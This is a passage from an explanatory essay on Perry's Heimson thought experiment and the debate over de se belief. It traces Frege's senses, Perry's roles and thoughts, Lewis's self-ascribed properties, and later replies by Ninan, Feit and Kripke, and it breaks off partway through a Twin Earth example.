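# Heimson, who believes he is Hume: a test case for beliefs about oneself

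## What is the Heimson case, and what did Perry use it to show?

The Heimson case is a thought experiment about people's beliefs about themselves. The Stanford philosopher John Perry published it in 1977, and philosophers of language and mind have used it ever since to test theories of belief. Its two characters are David Hume, the Scottish philosopher who wrote *A Treatise of Human Nature*, and Heimson, an invented man who thinks that he is Hume.

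Perry tells the story in only a few lines of *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977). One afternoon in 1775 Hume, alone in his study, thinks to himself "I wrote the *Treatise*". Heimson, who is "a bit crazy", says the same sentence to himself, alone in his own study. Hume wrote the book and Heimson did not, however closely Heimson's inner life at that moment resembles Hume's.

The puzzle is that three claims about the two men all look true, yet they cannot all be true together:

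1. Hume and Heimson believe the same thing.
2. What a person believes is true or false once and for all, never true for one believer and false for another.
3. Hume is right and Heimson is wrong.

If both men believe one thing, and that thing has one truth value, then they are both right or both wrong. Hardly anyone would deny that Heimson is wrong, so those two assumptions are more open to question. The puzzle does not depend on Heimson being mad. *The Problem of De Se Attitudes* (Feit and Capone 2013) traces a sane version back to Peter Geach, who in 1957 imagined several people, each of whom believes that he himself is clever. We seem to attribute one belief to all of them, but Geach could find no single proposition that they all believed.

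### Some terms

A *proposition* is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The proposition that somebody wrote the *Treatise* is the set of all worlds in which somebody did. A proposition is true or false of a whole world, so it has the same truth value for everyone in that world, including Hume and Heimson. Some philosophers define propositions differently, and a qualifying word such as "singular" marks propositions of those other kinds.

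An *indexical* is a word such as "I", "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, when John and Mary both say "I am hungry", John says that John is hungry and Mary says that Mary is. In his 1977 paper, Perry calls all these words "demonstratives". Many philosophers now reserve that name for words like "that" and "she", whose reference seems to depend on pointing or on the speaker's intention.

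Feit and Capone use an example to separate three kinds of belief. Barack Obama, while president, has amnesia and does not know who he is. He looks at a group photograph whose caption identifies a tall man as the president. Obama now believes that the president is tall. This is a belief *de dicto*, a belief that the world is a certain way, with a proposition as its object. He also believes, of the man in the picture, that this man is tall, which is a belief *de re*. The man is Obama, but Obama lacks the belief *de se* that he himself is tall, which he would express with "I". Perry calls beliefs of this last kind "self-locating", and his examples are Hume's thoughts "I am David Hume", "This is Edinburgh" and "It is now 1775".

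### The theory Perry was attacking

Perry devised the case to argue against Gottlob Frege, the German logician whose theory of meaning most later theories either develop or oppose. For Frege, an expression has a *sense* as well as a reference. The sense is what we know when we understand the expression, something like an ideal procedure for finding what it refers to. For a sentence, the procedure determines whether it is true. Perry takes from Frege the test that two sentences have different senses if a person understands both but accepts only one as true.

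Frege also spoke of *thoughts*. A Fregean thought is, first of all, the thing that is true or false, so if one sentence is true and another is not, they express different thoughts. Anyone can grasp a thought, and its truth value never changes. Frege then identified the two notions: the sense of a complete sentence simply is the thought it expresses. (He held, too, that this same thing is what the words after "believes that" refer to in a report of someone's belief.)

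Fregean thoughts are finer-grained than propositions. "2 + 3 = 5" and some long, true equation express the same proposition, since both hold in every possible world. They express different thoughts, however, because a competent person who miscalculates may accept the short equation and reject the long one.

Heck (2002), in *Do Demonstratives Have Senses?*, calls the identification of sense with thought substantive and even bold, because it makes the meaning of a sentence the same kind of thing as the content of a belief. Its obvious attraction is that it makes communication easy to explain. I say "John has gone fishing", you understand me, and you come to believe exactly what I believed, because what I believed is what my words mean.

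Indexicals such as "today" and "I" are a problem for Frege's view. Suppose someone says "Russia and Canada quarrelled today" truly on August 1 and falsely on August 2. For Frege, the words "Russia and Canada quarrelled" have an incomplete sense, with a gap for a time. Adding "when Nemtsanov defected" fills the gap, because that phrase has a sense that picks out a time. "Today" should fill it too, but what we know in understanding "today" is the same on both days. If that filled the gap, the whole sentence would have the same sense on both days and could not change its truth value. The day itself cannot fill the gap either, because it is an object, not a sense, and nothing about it favours any one of the countless senses that pick it out. Frege therefore needs what Perry calls a *completing sense*, and it is hard to see where he could get one. "I wrote the *Treatise*" raises the same difficulty,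 with a gap for a person instead of a time.

Frege might try to do without the completing sense in two ways. He might say that the sense of "today" is just the rule that leads from an utterance to the day of that utterance. But the rule stays constant while the truth value of the sentence changes, so the rule for a sentence cannot be a thought. Or he might put the day, or the person, straight into the thought, but this conflicts with his test for sameness of sense. Perry imagines looking at the harbour from downtown Oakland with a visitor. They can see the bow and stern of the aircraft carrier *Enterprise*, but a large building hides the middle. The visitor accepts "This is the *Enterprise*" when Perry points to the bow, where she can read the name, but refuses to believe "That is the *Enterprise*" when he points to the stern several blocks away. Both sentences apply the same predicate to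 the same ship, so a thought made of the ship and the predicate would be the same for both. Yet she accepts one and rejects the other, so by Frege's test their senses differ.

The remaining option is to look for the completing sense in the speaker's mind. Perhaps my "today" has the sense of some description that I believe fits today, and my "I" has the sense of some description that I believe fits me. Perry thinks this is as close as we are likely to get to what Frege meant.

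### Rip Van Winkle, then Heimson

Perry has three objections to this proposal. He calls them the irrelevancy, the non-necessity and the nonsufficiency of belief, and he uses Heimson in the last.

The description I associate with "today" is irrelevant to what I say when I use the word. Suppose I believe that today is October 14 and say "Today is sunny and bright", but it is really the 15th and the weather is dull. I am wrong, even if the 14th was sunny and bright.

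I don't need a correct description of the day, or any idea of the date, to say something true or false with "today".

Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years in Washington Irving's tale, illustrates both. He wakes on October 20, 1823 and says with conviction that today is October 20, 1803, which is false. If the description in his head determined which day he was talking about, he would be talking about that day in 1803, and he would be right. If "today" needed a correct description to refer to anything, his statement would be neither true nor false.

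For his *nonsufficiency* objection, Perry switches from "today" to "I", where he finds the point clearest. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Hume supplies some completing sense when he thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", and then argues as follows.

Heimson cannot think Hume's thought by using the same sentence Hume uses, because Hume's thought is true, Heimson's is false, and one thought cannot be both.

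But anyone can grasp any Fregean thought. If Hume's thought is a complete sense made up of ordinary parts, Heimson should be able to grasp it without using the word "I", as long as he finds a true sentence with that sense.

Perry offers Heimson the thought "The author of the *Inquiries* wrote the *Treatise*". (The *Inquiries* are two later books of Hume's.) This is true, and it is about Hume even when Heimson thinks it. But suppose that in 1775 Hume remembers writing the *Treatise* and has forgotten that he wrote the *Inquiries*. He then accepts "I wrote the *Treatise*" and rejects "The author of the *Inquiries* wrote the *Treatise*", so the two sentences differ in sense by Frege's own test. Since Frege identifies sense with thought, the thoughts differ too, and Heimson is still not thinking Hume's thought.

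A Fregean can answer that Perry picked a bad description, and that on each occasion there must be *some* indexical-free sentence which, for Hume, was equivalent to "I wrote the *Treatise*". Perry sees no reason to believe this, and he uses Heimson's delusion to argue against it. Every accurate description that Heimson would apply to himself in fact describes Hume. If such descriptions gave "I" its sense, Heimson's "I" would refer to Hume, and his deluded thought would be true. Perry adds that he is not at all sure he has an indexical-free description of himself.

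This last step shifts the burden of proof but does not show that no such sentence exists. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979) closes much of that gap. It begins with a shopper, Perry himself, who follows a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket until he realises that the torn sack is in his own cart. Suppose he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. His belief that this philosopher is making a mess explains why he stops and looks in his cart only if he also believes that *he* is this philosopher, and that further belief again requires the indexical. The description may also not fit him, since he may have shaved that morning and gone to the A & P. In that case the thought built on the description is false, while what he would express by "I am making a mess" is true. So even a believer who has a description of himself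 cannot simply substitute it for "I".

### A sense that only Hume can grasp

Frege had a different answer for "I". He wrote that each of us appears to himself "in a particular and primitive way" in which he appears to nobody else. When Frege's character Dr. Lauben thinks that he himself is wounded, he thinks of himself in this way, and only he can grasp the resulting thought. When he speaks to other people, he has to use "I" in some public sense, perhaps that of the person speaking to you at this moment.

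If this is right, no sentence could have given Heimson access to Hume's thought. Perry suspects, but says he is not certain, that Frege adopted the doctrine because he foresaw a problem like this. Either way, the doctrine is a serious problem for Frege, because he held that anyone could grasp a thought and that people could share thoughts in conversation.

Perry makes two replies. The first is that we have no reason to believe in private senses of "I". Such a sense could not be a compound of ordinary senses, because anyone who grasped the parts could grasp the whole. It would have to be primitive and correspond to some simple aspect of me that I alone *have*, not just one that I alone am *aware of*. I may be the only person who knows that a certain fountain pen is scratchy, but "the scratchy thing" does not single out that pen, since other pens may be scratchy too. If everyone's special aspect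 were incommunicable, I could never check that mine was unique, yet I know that I am thinking about myself when I think "I".

The other reply is that the doctrine would also have to cover "now". A department meeting starts at noon on September 15, 1976. A member can believe the day before that it starts at that time, go on believing it through the meeting, and still reject "The meeting starts now" at noon exactly, because he has lost track of time. No other way of specifying the time would help him. So Frege would need every moment to have a primitive way of appearing to us only while it lasts, and thoughts that people could think only then. Perry finds this very implausible.

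The reply about "now" seems the better of the two. The reply about aspects assumes that a sense picks out its object by some feature of that object, which a Fregean may deny. Feit and Capone describe a version in which a self-concept picks out its owner without describing him, but they add that its defenders need to explain clearly how that works. In the 1979 paper, Perry admits that he has no knock-down argument against propositions accessible only to one person or at one moment. He says that he believes only in a common actual world, and that indexicals give him no reason to change his mind.

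### Perry's solution: roles and thoughts

Frege treated sense and thought as the same thing, so he could not let senses be rules or let thoughts contain objects. Perry separates sense from thought, which allows him to accept both ideas.

The sense of an indexical becomes its *role*, a rule that leads from a context of utterance to a reference. "I" leads to the speaker, "today" to the day of the utterance, "yesterday" to the day before it. A whole sentence has a role too, which leads from a context to a truth value. Write S(d) for a sentence containing the indexical d, and S( ) for what is left when we take d out. Then:

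The sentence S(d) is true in context c if and only if the object d picks out in c falls under the concept S( ) refers to.

The *thought* becomes a pair of the object that the indexical picks out and the incomplete sense of the rest of the sentence. This is close to what philosophers now call a *singular proposition*, which consists of an individual and a property, such as Heimson and having written the *Treatise*. Perry took much of this framework from David Kaplan, whose unpublished work on the logic of demonstratives similarly distinguished the "character" of an expression from its "content". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still explains the matter in Kaplan's terms.

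In Perry's vocabulary, a person *entertains* a sense and thereby *apprehends* a thought. Hume and Heimson entertain the same sense, the role of "I wrote the *Treatise*". In Hume's context, it leads to the thought made up of Hume and the sense of "( ) wrote the *Treatise*", which is true. In Heimson's, it leads to the thought made up of Heimson and that same incomplete sense, which is false. As Perry puts it, "Hume is right, Heimson is crazy". Neither man has thoughts that only he can apprehend. Heimson can apprehend the true thought about Hume, for instance by thinking "Hume wrote the *Treatise*", but he cannot do so using "I".

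On this account, claim 1 of the puzzle is false if it means that the two men have the same thought, and true if it means only that they are in the same frame of mind. Claims 2 and 3 stand. David Lewis, who took up the case two years later, kept claim 1 and gave up claim 2. Later readers have tended to stress what the two men share. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) presents the case as an "argument from sameness", according to which a good theory must find something important that Hume and Heimson have in common. Perry himself relied mostly on the difference between them. His argument against Frege starts from the fact that Hume is right and Heimson is wrong.

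### The bear

Even if Hume and Heimson believe different things, Perry argues that the sense they share matters because senses explain what people do. He illustrates this with an example involving a bear.

Suppose you and Perry each entertain the sense of "A bear is about to attack me". You both roll up into a ball and try to keep still, though his thought is about him and yours is about you. Now suppose you both apprehend the thought that a bear is about to attack Perry. He rolls up into a ball, and you run for help. You behave differently although you share the thought, because he apprehends it through the sense of "me" and you apprehend it through the sense of "him" or "Perry". In both cases, behaviour corresponds to the sense rather than the thought.

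The same is true of beliefs about time. The day before a noon meeting, you think "The meeting begins tomorrow at noon" and stay in your chair. The next day you think the same thought as "The meeting begins now", and you jump up and run down the hall.

Perry offered this as "the barest suggestion" of an answer, but it may be the most durable part of the paper. It doesn't depend on examples of madness or amnesia because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people often agree on all the relevant facts and still respond differently. It also explains the appeal of claim 1. If a visitor came to the door asking for the author of the *Treatise*, we would expect both Hume and Heimson to step forward, and for the same reason.

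Ordinary belief reports mostly preserve the thought. If Mary says on August 1, "I believe that Russia and Canada quarrelled today", someone reporting her belief the next day has to say that she believed they quarrelled *yesterday*. Repeating "today" would keep the sense but get the day wrong. Perry concludes that the words after "believes that" refer to the thought, so this part of Frege's theory can stay.

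The separation has an awkward consequence. Mary points at Venus in the morning and says that she believes it is the Morning Star. In the evening she points at Venus again and says that she believes it is not. The object is the same both times, so on Perry's account she believes a thought and its negation, though she has neither changed her mind nor reasoned badly. Perry accepts this result. He says that a thoughtful person avoids accepting a sentence and its negation *in the same context*, and Mary does avoid this. He thinks the result looks wrong only because of the habit of identifying sense with thought.

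In the 1979 paper Perry replaced "entertaining senses" with a plainer term, *belief state*. People who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, and we can expect each of them to look into his or her own cart, although each believes something different. A belief state determines what a person believes only together with that person's situation. Most of us change belief states as time passes, moving from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" to "The meeting has begun", and so keep the same belief about noon. Rip Van Winkle woke in the same belief states in which he had fallen asleep. Because twenty years had passed, he now had new beliefs, most of them false, including the belief that he was a young man.

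## Why did Lewis say that Heimson and Hume believe the same thing?

Perry had used the case to argue against Frege. Two years after Perry published it, the philosopher David Lewis used it in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) to argue against a view he had held until recently, that the objects of belief (the things people believe) are propositions. He concluded that Hume and Heimson believe exactly the same thing, and that it cannot be a proposition because Hume's belief is true and Heimson's is false.

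Lewis still wanted all beliefs to have the same kind of object, as they did in the view he was giving up. If he hears the patter of little feet at home, he expects Bruce, his cat. In someone else's house he might expect a cat but no particular cat, and at other times he expects winter, or fatigue. Going by grammar, the objects of these expectations are an animal, a strangely unspecific animal, a season and a state. Philosophers had made the objects uniform by giving every expectation a proposition as its object, for instance that some cat or other is about to turn up. Lewis valued this uniformity mainly for its use in psychology. Beliefs and desires combine to cause what we do, and we keep track of these causes through the logical relations among their objects. Those relations would be hard to describe if the objects were of such different kinds.

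Lewis set aside the well-known difficulty that all true equations express the same proposition, yet a person can believe some and doubt others. He suspected that it had little to do with his topic, and he asked readers to imagine perfectly rational believers who never make such mistakes.

### From propositions to properties

Lewis proposed that the objects of belief are properties. He took a property to be the set of all possible beings, actual or not, that have it. He used the word broadly, so being taller than any Swede ever was or will be counts as a property, and so does inhabiting a world where people will someday live on at least five planets.

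Properties of this last sort let him convert any proposition into a property. If P is a proposition, let P* be the corresponding property:

P* = the set of all possible beings that inhabit a world in P.

Instead of saying that someone believes P, Lewis says that she takes herself to have P*. The conversion loses no information, because two different propositions always yield two different properties. If P and Q differ, some world belongs to one of them and not to the other, and the inhabitants of that world have one of the properties P* and Q* and lack the other. (Lewis counts each world as a part of itself, and so as one of its own inhabitants. That way he need not worry about empty worlds.)

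Not every property can be converted into a proposition. Either all the inhabitants of a world have P*, the property of living in a world where P holds, or none do. But in the actual world, Hume has the property of being Hume and Heimson lacks it. So no set of worlds corresponds to being Hume, and none corresponds to having written the *Treatise* or to being hungry.

Lewis called the relation between a believer and such a property *self-ascription*. Feit (2013) points out in *Belief Reports and the Property Theory of Content* that this relation is necessarily reflexive, because to self-ascribe a property is to ascribe it to yourself. The relation covers impersonal beliefs too. A person who believes that cyanoacrylate glue dissolves in acetone self-ascribes the property of inhabiting a world where it does, and so has an opinion about which possible world she is in.

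Lewis thought that once belief is described this way, it seems arbitrary to limit it to opinions about which world we live in. People also have opinions about where they are in space and time. He borrowed an example from Perry, in which an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. With each book, he can rule out some worlds he might have been living in, but reading alone cannot guarantee that he will learn he is in aisle five on floor six. To know that, he has to self-ascribe the property of being in that aisle, which nearly everyone else in his world lacks. Lewis also gave a purer example, in which two gods know every true proposition but neither knows which of the two he is.

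Lewis therefore held that all belief is belief *de se*. Belief *de dicto* is the special case in which the self-ascribed property corresponds to a proposition. He rejected Perry's use of "self-locating" for a special class of beliefs because he thought every belief locates the believer somewhere, if only among possible worlds. He presented his account in terms of his own conviction that other possible worlds are as concrete as ours, but he allowed that most analyses of this kind work equally well for people who think of worlds as abstract descriptions.

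### Heimson could not have been Hume

In Perry's version of the case, Heimson says "I wrote the *Treatise*", though Perry mentions that Heimson also thinks he is Hume. Lewis dropped the claim about the book and kept the belief "I am Hume". He then found two problems with the view that Heimson believes a proposition, and only one of them depends on this small change.

That problem starts from the fact that Heimson could not have been Hume. There are presumably possible worlds in which Heimson had the talent to write the *Treatise* and wrote it before Hume could. The set of those worlds is a proposition that is false but could have been true, and a defender of propositions could say that Perry's Heimson believes it. The defender has no similar proposition to offer for "I am Hume", because there is no possible world in which Heimson is Hume.

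Lewis argued in two steps that Heimson could not have been Hume. First, suppose that in some world Heimson and Hume were literally one person. From the standpoint of that world, the actual difference between Heimson and Hume would be a difference between Hume and Hume, which is absurd. Second, Lewis considered a looser sort of identity. He held that each person inhabits only one world and is represented in others by *counterparts*, people who resemble him closely enough in the ways that matter. Heimson and Hume might therefore be "vicariously" identical if somebody in another world were a counterpart of both. Lewis ruled this out by stipulating that the two have almost nothing in common in their origins, notable attributes or deeds, so nobody could resemble both of them closely enough.

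The set of worlds where Heimson is Hume is therefore the empty set. Lewis thought this an unsuitable thing to believe, even for a madman. He admitted that ordinary people seem to believe the empty proposition in some guise when they make mistakes in arithmetic, but Heimson's error doesn't look like one. The propositional view also has trouble with Hume's belief. If the object of Hume's belief that he is Hume were the proposition that Hume is Hume, he would believe only what everyone believes, and amnesia could not have made him lose that belief.

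The difficulty disappears if Heimson's belief consists in ascribing a property to himself. Being Hume is a possible property, since Hume had it. Heimson could not have had it, but he can still self-ascribe it. Lewis reasoned the same way about desire. He supposed that he might want to be a poached egg, of the ordinary kind that does not walk or talk. There are no worlds in which he is one, because no poached egg resembles him enough to be his counterpart, so a proposition about such worlds would again be empty. But the property he would want is a possible one, since plenty of actual eggs have it.

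### Two men in one world

The other problem concerns truth, and it arises just as well for "I wrote the *Treatise*". It is close to the puzzle that Perry had set Frege, with sets of worlds in place of Fregean thoughts:

1. Hume believes that he is Hume by believing some proposition, and since he is right, that proposition is true.
2. Heimson believes just what Hume believes, so he believes this same proposition.
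3. Hume and Heimson inhabit the same world, and a proposition that is true in a world is true for everyone there.
4. So Heimson believes something true, and he is right.

But Heimson is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on which proposition we pick, only on its having the same truth value for both men. Ninan notes in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?* that it therefore threatens not only Lewis's official target but any view on which the objects of belief have the same truth value for everyone, including views that build propositions out of individuals and properties or out of Fregean senses.

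Lewis saw two possible responses to the case. We can deny, as Perry had, that Heimson believes what Hume did, or we can say that both men believe the same thing, Hume truly and Heimson falsely. Lewis granted that in some sense they believe different things, but he insisted that there must also be "a central and important sense" in which they believe alike. He gave two reasons.

One of Lewis's reasons is linguistic. The predicate "believes he is Hume" applies to both men. An opponent may reply that it means different things in the two cases: Heimson believes that Heimson is Hume, and Hume believes that Hume is Hume. Lewis answered with the sentence "Not everyone believes that he is Hume". This is obviously true, even though everyone believes that Hume is Hume. So there must be a predicate with a single meaning that is true of a few people, such as Hume and Heimson, and false of the rest of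 us.

This does not fully establish that the two beliefs have the same object. "Voted for himself" also has a single meaning, but it can be true of two candidates who voted for different people. Lewis put less weight on the point about language, and elsewhere in the paper he regretted that philosophers had mixed up the study of what people believe with the study of how we report it.

### Beliefs in the head

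Lewis thought the more important reason was that Heimson's head may perfectly match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes. Lewis did not define a perfect match, but Ninan takes him to mean that the two men are in the same brain states, or in states that play the same causal roles inside them. If two men can match in this way and still believe different things, Lewis wrote, "then beliefs ain't in the head!" What you believe would then depend on who you are as well as on the state you are in.

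Lewis objected to that result because he held that we assign objects of belief mainly to characterise states of the head by their causal roles: which perceptions produce them, what other attitudes they lead to, and what behaviour results. Hume's state and Heimson's play the same causal role. If we assign the two states different objects merely because one of them belongs to Hume, we distinguish them by something that has no bearing on that role, and the objects no longer serve their main purpose.

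Lewis knew that many philosophers of language had recently come to believe that *meanings* are not in the head. He imagined a speaker called Hilary, an allusion to Hilary Putnam, who had argued for this view. Hilary says that elms are threatened by disease, and the meaning of his sentence depends partly on things outside him. Lewis thought the view might well be correct, but he concluded that if what is in Hilary's head doesn't fix the meaning of his sentence, then its meaning is a poor guide to what he believes.

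This is partly a decision about terminology, as Lewis nearly admitted. He told readers to mean what they liked by "object of an attitude". But if they chose something that the state of the head did not determine, they would need something else to capture causal roles, and he preferred to keep the name for that. The premise that beliefs are in the head is still controversial, and philosophers who reject it need not accept the argument.

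Anyone who accepts Lewis's argument must conclude that Hume and Heimson believe the same thing, Hume truly and Heimson falsely, so what they believe is not a proposition. Lewis took it to be the property of being Hume. Each man self-ascribes this property, and a self-ascription is correct if and only if the believer has the property, so Hume's is correct and Heimson's is not. The same explanation applies to Perry's original sentence, where the shared object would be the property of having written the *Treatise*.

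### Perry's account with two objects

Lewis thought that Perry had recognized what the two men have in common. To compare Perry's theory with his own, Lewis restated it in his own vocabulary, ignoring any difference between properties and Perry's incomplete senses. In this restatement, each belief has two objects.

The *first object* pairs an individual with a property, and the belief is true if and only if the individual has the property. This corresponds to Perry's thought. The *second object* is a function that takes a believer and yields a first object, and it corresponds to Perry's role. For the belief "I am Hume", the function f works like this:

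f(x) = ⟨x, being Hume⟩

f(Hume) = ⟨Hume, being Hume⟩, which is true

f(Heimson) = ⟨Heimson, being Hume⟩, which is false

Heimson and Hume share the function, but it gives them different pairs. Lewis thought psychology requires beliefs to be in the head, and theirs are if we judge them by their second object, the function, but not if we judge them by their first objects, the pairs.

Perry needs the first object to determine whether a belief is true and to account for a kind of agreement that Lewis illustrated with an example. Suppose that Heimson convinces his psychiatrist that Heimson is Hume. The two of them now share a belief, in a sense that Lewis considered just as legitimate as the sense in which Heimson and Hume share one. The psychiatrist does not think that he himself is Hume, but his belief and Heimson's have the same first object, the pair ⟨Heimson, being Hume⟩.

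| Believer | What he would say | Shares a first object with | Shares a second object with | Is he right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | "I am Hume" | Neither of the others | Heimson | Yes |
| Heimson | "I am Hume" | The psychiatrist | Hume | No |
| The psychiatrist | "My patient is Hume" | Heimson | Neither of the others | No |

Ninan calls two beliefs *functionally similar* if they play the same causal role in relation to action and other attitudes, and *agreement-similar* if two people agree on something by holding them. Heimson's belief is functionally similar to Hume's, since both men are inclined to sign their letters "David Hume" and the psychiatrist is not. But Heimson agrees with the psychiatrist. Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, hold that Hume and Heimson do not agree, because two people cannot agree if one of them is right and the other is wrong. Lewis need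 not dispute this if he claims only that they believe *alike*, but he then needs some other account of what Heimson and the psychiatrist have in common.

### What the psychiatrist believes

Perry's pairs seem well suited to this purpose because they let a person ascribe a property to anyone, including himself. Lewis used only self-ascription, so he analyzed the psychiatrist's *de re* belief as a combination of something the psychiatrist self-ascribes and a fact about whom he is dealing with.

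Lewis began by defining what it is to ascribe a property to someone under a description. His descriptions need not be verbal, and they can be relations in which the believer stands to the person. Take a believer, a property X, an individual Y and a description Z. The believer ascribes X to Y under Z if and only if:

1. Y is the only thing to which the believer bears the relation Z, and
2. the believer self-ascribes the property of bearing Z to exactly one thing, which has X.

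The psychiatrist sits opposite Heimson and no other patient. He also self-ascribes the property of sitting opposite exactly one patient, who is Hume. So he ascribes being Hume to Heimson under the description "the patient sitting opposite me". His self-ascription is mistaken, because that patient is not Hume.

Lewis held that to have a belief *de re* about someone, we must stand in a *relation of acquaintance* to them, in which our states depend extensively on theirs, through causes of a kind suited to passing on information reliably. So not every description is enough. I may be sure that the shortest spy is a spy without having a belief about any particular person. But we can have beliefs *de re* about people we know, authors we have read, Hume and others among the famous dead, and the driver of the car in front, even if our information about them is badly wrong. Other kinds of causal connection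 are not enough. If a stranger has repeatedly given me his germs and caused the traffic jams that made me late, that alone doesn't let me have beliefs about him in particular.

Lewis also allowed descriptions that capture a person's *essence*, the property shared by that person and all of his counterparts and by nothing else. He thought we hardly ever know a person's essence, and he doubted that Hume knew his own. The psychiatrist would be especially unlikely to use Heimson's, because it is so unlike Hume's that it would be difficult to believe that something had it and was Hume. The relation of sitting opposite raises no such difficulty, since some possible psychiatrist does sit opposite Hume. The property that Heimson's psychiatrist self-ascribes is therefore possible, and Lewis need not say that the psychiatrist believes the empty proposition.

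Suppose that Heimson's brother had quietly taken the chair before the psychiatrist formed any opinion, and that the psychiatrist's head had ended up in the same state. On this treatment, the psychiatrist would have self-ascribed the same property but ascribed being Hume to the brother. Lewis accepted the consequence that beliefs *de re* are not in the head, and he went further, saying that they "are not really beliefs". They are states of affairs that hold partly because of what the subject self-ascribes and partly because of facts that have nothing to do with the subject's attitudes. Only the self-ascriptions belong to the subject's system of beliefs.

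Heimson's own belief fits the same definition. Everyone bears the relation of identity to himself alone, and Lewis regarded identity as the best possible case of acquaintance. So Lewis explained the agreement between Heimson and the psychiatrist by saying that both ascribe being Hume to Heimson, Heimson under the relation of identity and the psychiatrist under the relation of sitting opposite.

The choice of relation still matters when a person has a belief about himself. In an example Lewis took from Kaplan, Lewis sees the reflection of a man whose pants are on fire and doesn't realize that he is that man. He believes *de re* of himself, under the description "the one I am watching", that his pants are on fire, but he doesn't yet self-ascribe the property of wearing burning pants.

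### A simpler theory, or the same one?

Lewis was sure that Perry's theory worked as well as his own, "but it is more complicated", and he doubted that the extra complexity had any benefit. Whenever Lewis would say that someone self-ascribes a property F, Perry can say that the first object of the belief is the pair of that person and F, and that the second object is the function that takes any y to ⟨y, F⟩. Perry can therefore explain anything that Lewis can, which is why Lewis granted that the theory worked as well as his own.

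Lewis argued that his account could also provide all the first and second objects that Perry assigns to a person's beliefs, because they can be worked out from the person's self-ascriptions and the relevant facts about whom he is acquainted with. In Lewis's view, Perry's scheme is therefore redundant, since it represents much more than the person's beliefs.

Feit (1996), in *Subjectivity and the Objects of Belief*, argued that, on plausible assumptions, the two theories are equivalent "in a strong sense", and that Perry's belief states are best understood as self-ascribed properties. This is plausible because a function that maps each person to the claim that this person is Hume divides people exactly as the property of being Hume does, so we can construct either one from the other.

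If that is right, Heimson's case cannot by itself decide between Perry's view and Lewis's, and we have to compare their advantages and drawbacks. Perry can keep the principle that what a person believes is true or false once and for all, and he can count the psychiatrist's opinion of Heimson as a belief like any other. Lewis needs only one object for each belief, but he has to accept that two people can believe the same thing and only one of them be right, and that the psychiatrist's opinion of Heimson is not, strictly speaking, a belief.

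## Which steps of the argument are disputed?

Lewis raised two problems for the view that Heimson believes a proposition: Heimson could not have been Hume, and he is wrong where Hume is right. Critics have answered both. Many suspect that the case has little to do with beliefs about oneself in particular, and Ninan calls them *de se* sceptics. They may accept that we have *de se* beliefs, and even that these beliefs are unusual, but they deny that such beliefs raise any problem for theories of belief that other beliefs don't already raise. Ninan thinks the sceptics are ultimately mistaken, but that the impossibility of Heimson being Hume helps their case.

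### Heimson's wife

Suppose Heimson's wife also believes that he is Hume. The set of worlds in which Heimson is Hume is empty, so it describes her belief no better than it describes his. But her belief is about her husband, not herself. Ninan concludes that the impossible identity is a general problem for describing beliefs by sets of possible worlds, and that we could have noticed it without considering beliefs *de se*.

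Ordinary mistakes about names also lead people to believe things that are true in no possible world. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. Someone who thinks that Hesperus is Mars has such a belief, because Venus and Mars could not have been the same planet. So does someone who thinks that Hesperus and Phosphorus are different planets, because Venus could not have been two planets.

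Lewis can treat the wife as he treated the psychiatrist. She self-ascribes the property of being married to exactly one man, who is Hume. Hume was a bachelor, but some possible woman has that property. This protects Lewis's theory but doesn't restore his argument for it, because a defender of propositions can try a similar reply. The defender could say that the wife believes that the man who fits a certain description is Hume, and that Heimson believes something similar.

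In discussing Perry's messy shopper, Feit argued that such descriptions are not always available. A believer may suspect that his universe has two regions that match in every qualitative detail. He will then think that no qualitative description fits only one man, though he can still have beliefs about himself. Ninan replies that the suspicion raises the same problem for beliefs about other people. If Heimson's wife has the same suspicion, she lacks a unique description of her husband, but she can still believe that he is Hume.

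A follower of Lewis might reply that the wife's belief is *de se*, since she thinks of Heimson as *her* husband. Ninan allows for this reply by saying only that her belief is not obviously *de se*. But the reply relies on Lewis's account of beliefs about other people, so it will not persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that account.

A defender of propositions could also concede that Heimson believes something impossible. Kripke's criticism of Lewis in *The First Person*, a revised lecture from 2006, makes this easier to accept. As Kripke sees it, Lewis begins with worlds described in a language without words like "I" and "now", and then has to add which inhabitant is the believer. Kripke objects that nobody speaks such a language. We describe possibilities in our own languages, and I can use "I" to say how things might have gone for me. Lewis himself held that each of us is as well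 acquainted with himself as anyone could be with anything. Kripke asks why a person can't use this acquaintance to fix what "I" refers to, and then use the word to express genuine propositions.

On Kripke's view, Heimson's "I am Hume" expresses a proposition about Heimson that is false in every world. Lewis thought such a proposition unsuitable to believe, but he had limited his discussion to perfectly rational believers. Kripke notes that this left out truths such as "Water is H2O", which could not have been false but which we can discover only by investigation. Someone who rejects that sentence may be badly informed without being illogical, and Heimson could be making the same kind of mistake. Kripke's view does less to explain what Heimson and Hume have in common. On his account, they share the rule by which each fixes the reference of "I", which is closer to Perry's answer than to Lewis's.

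### Elms and twins

Lewis's other problem depends on the premise that two people whose heads match in every relevant way believe the same thing. This is a form of *internalism*, the view that what we believe depends only on what is inside us. *Externalists* hold that it depends partly on our surroundings. Ninan observes that internalism is not very popular now and several sceptics reject Lewis's premise.

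Hilary Putnam's example of the elm shows why people became externalists. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that he had the same idea of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because experts in his community could tell the trees apart. Putnam's double lives on an imaginary planet just like ours, except that its people swap the words "elm" and "beech". The double is in the same state of mind as Putnam, but when he says "elm" he is talking about beeches. This example was behind Lewis's remark that meaning can be a poor guide to belief.

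Heimson and Hume may be just another pair of people whose internal mental states match. Ninan tests this by applying Lewis's argument to an example from Putnam. Oscar lives on Earth, where water is H2O. Twin Oscar lives on a distant planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the oceans and falls from the sky. Each thinks "Water contains hydrogen".

1. Their heads match, so by Lewis's premise they believe the same thing.
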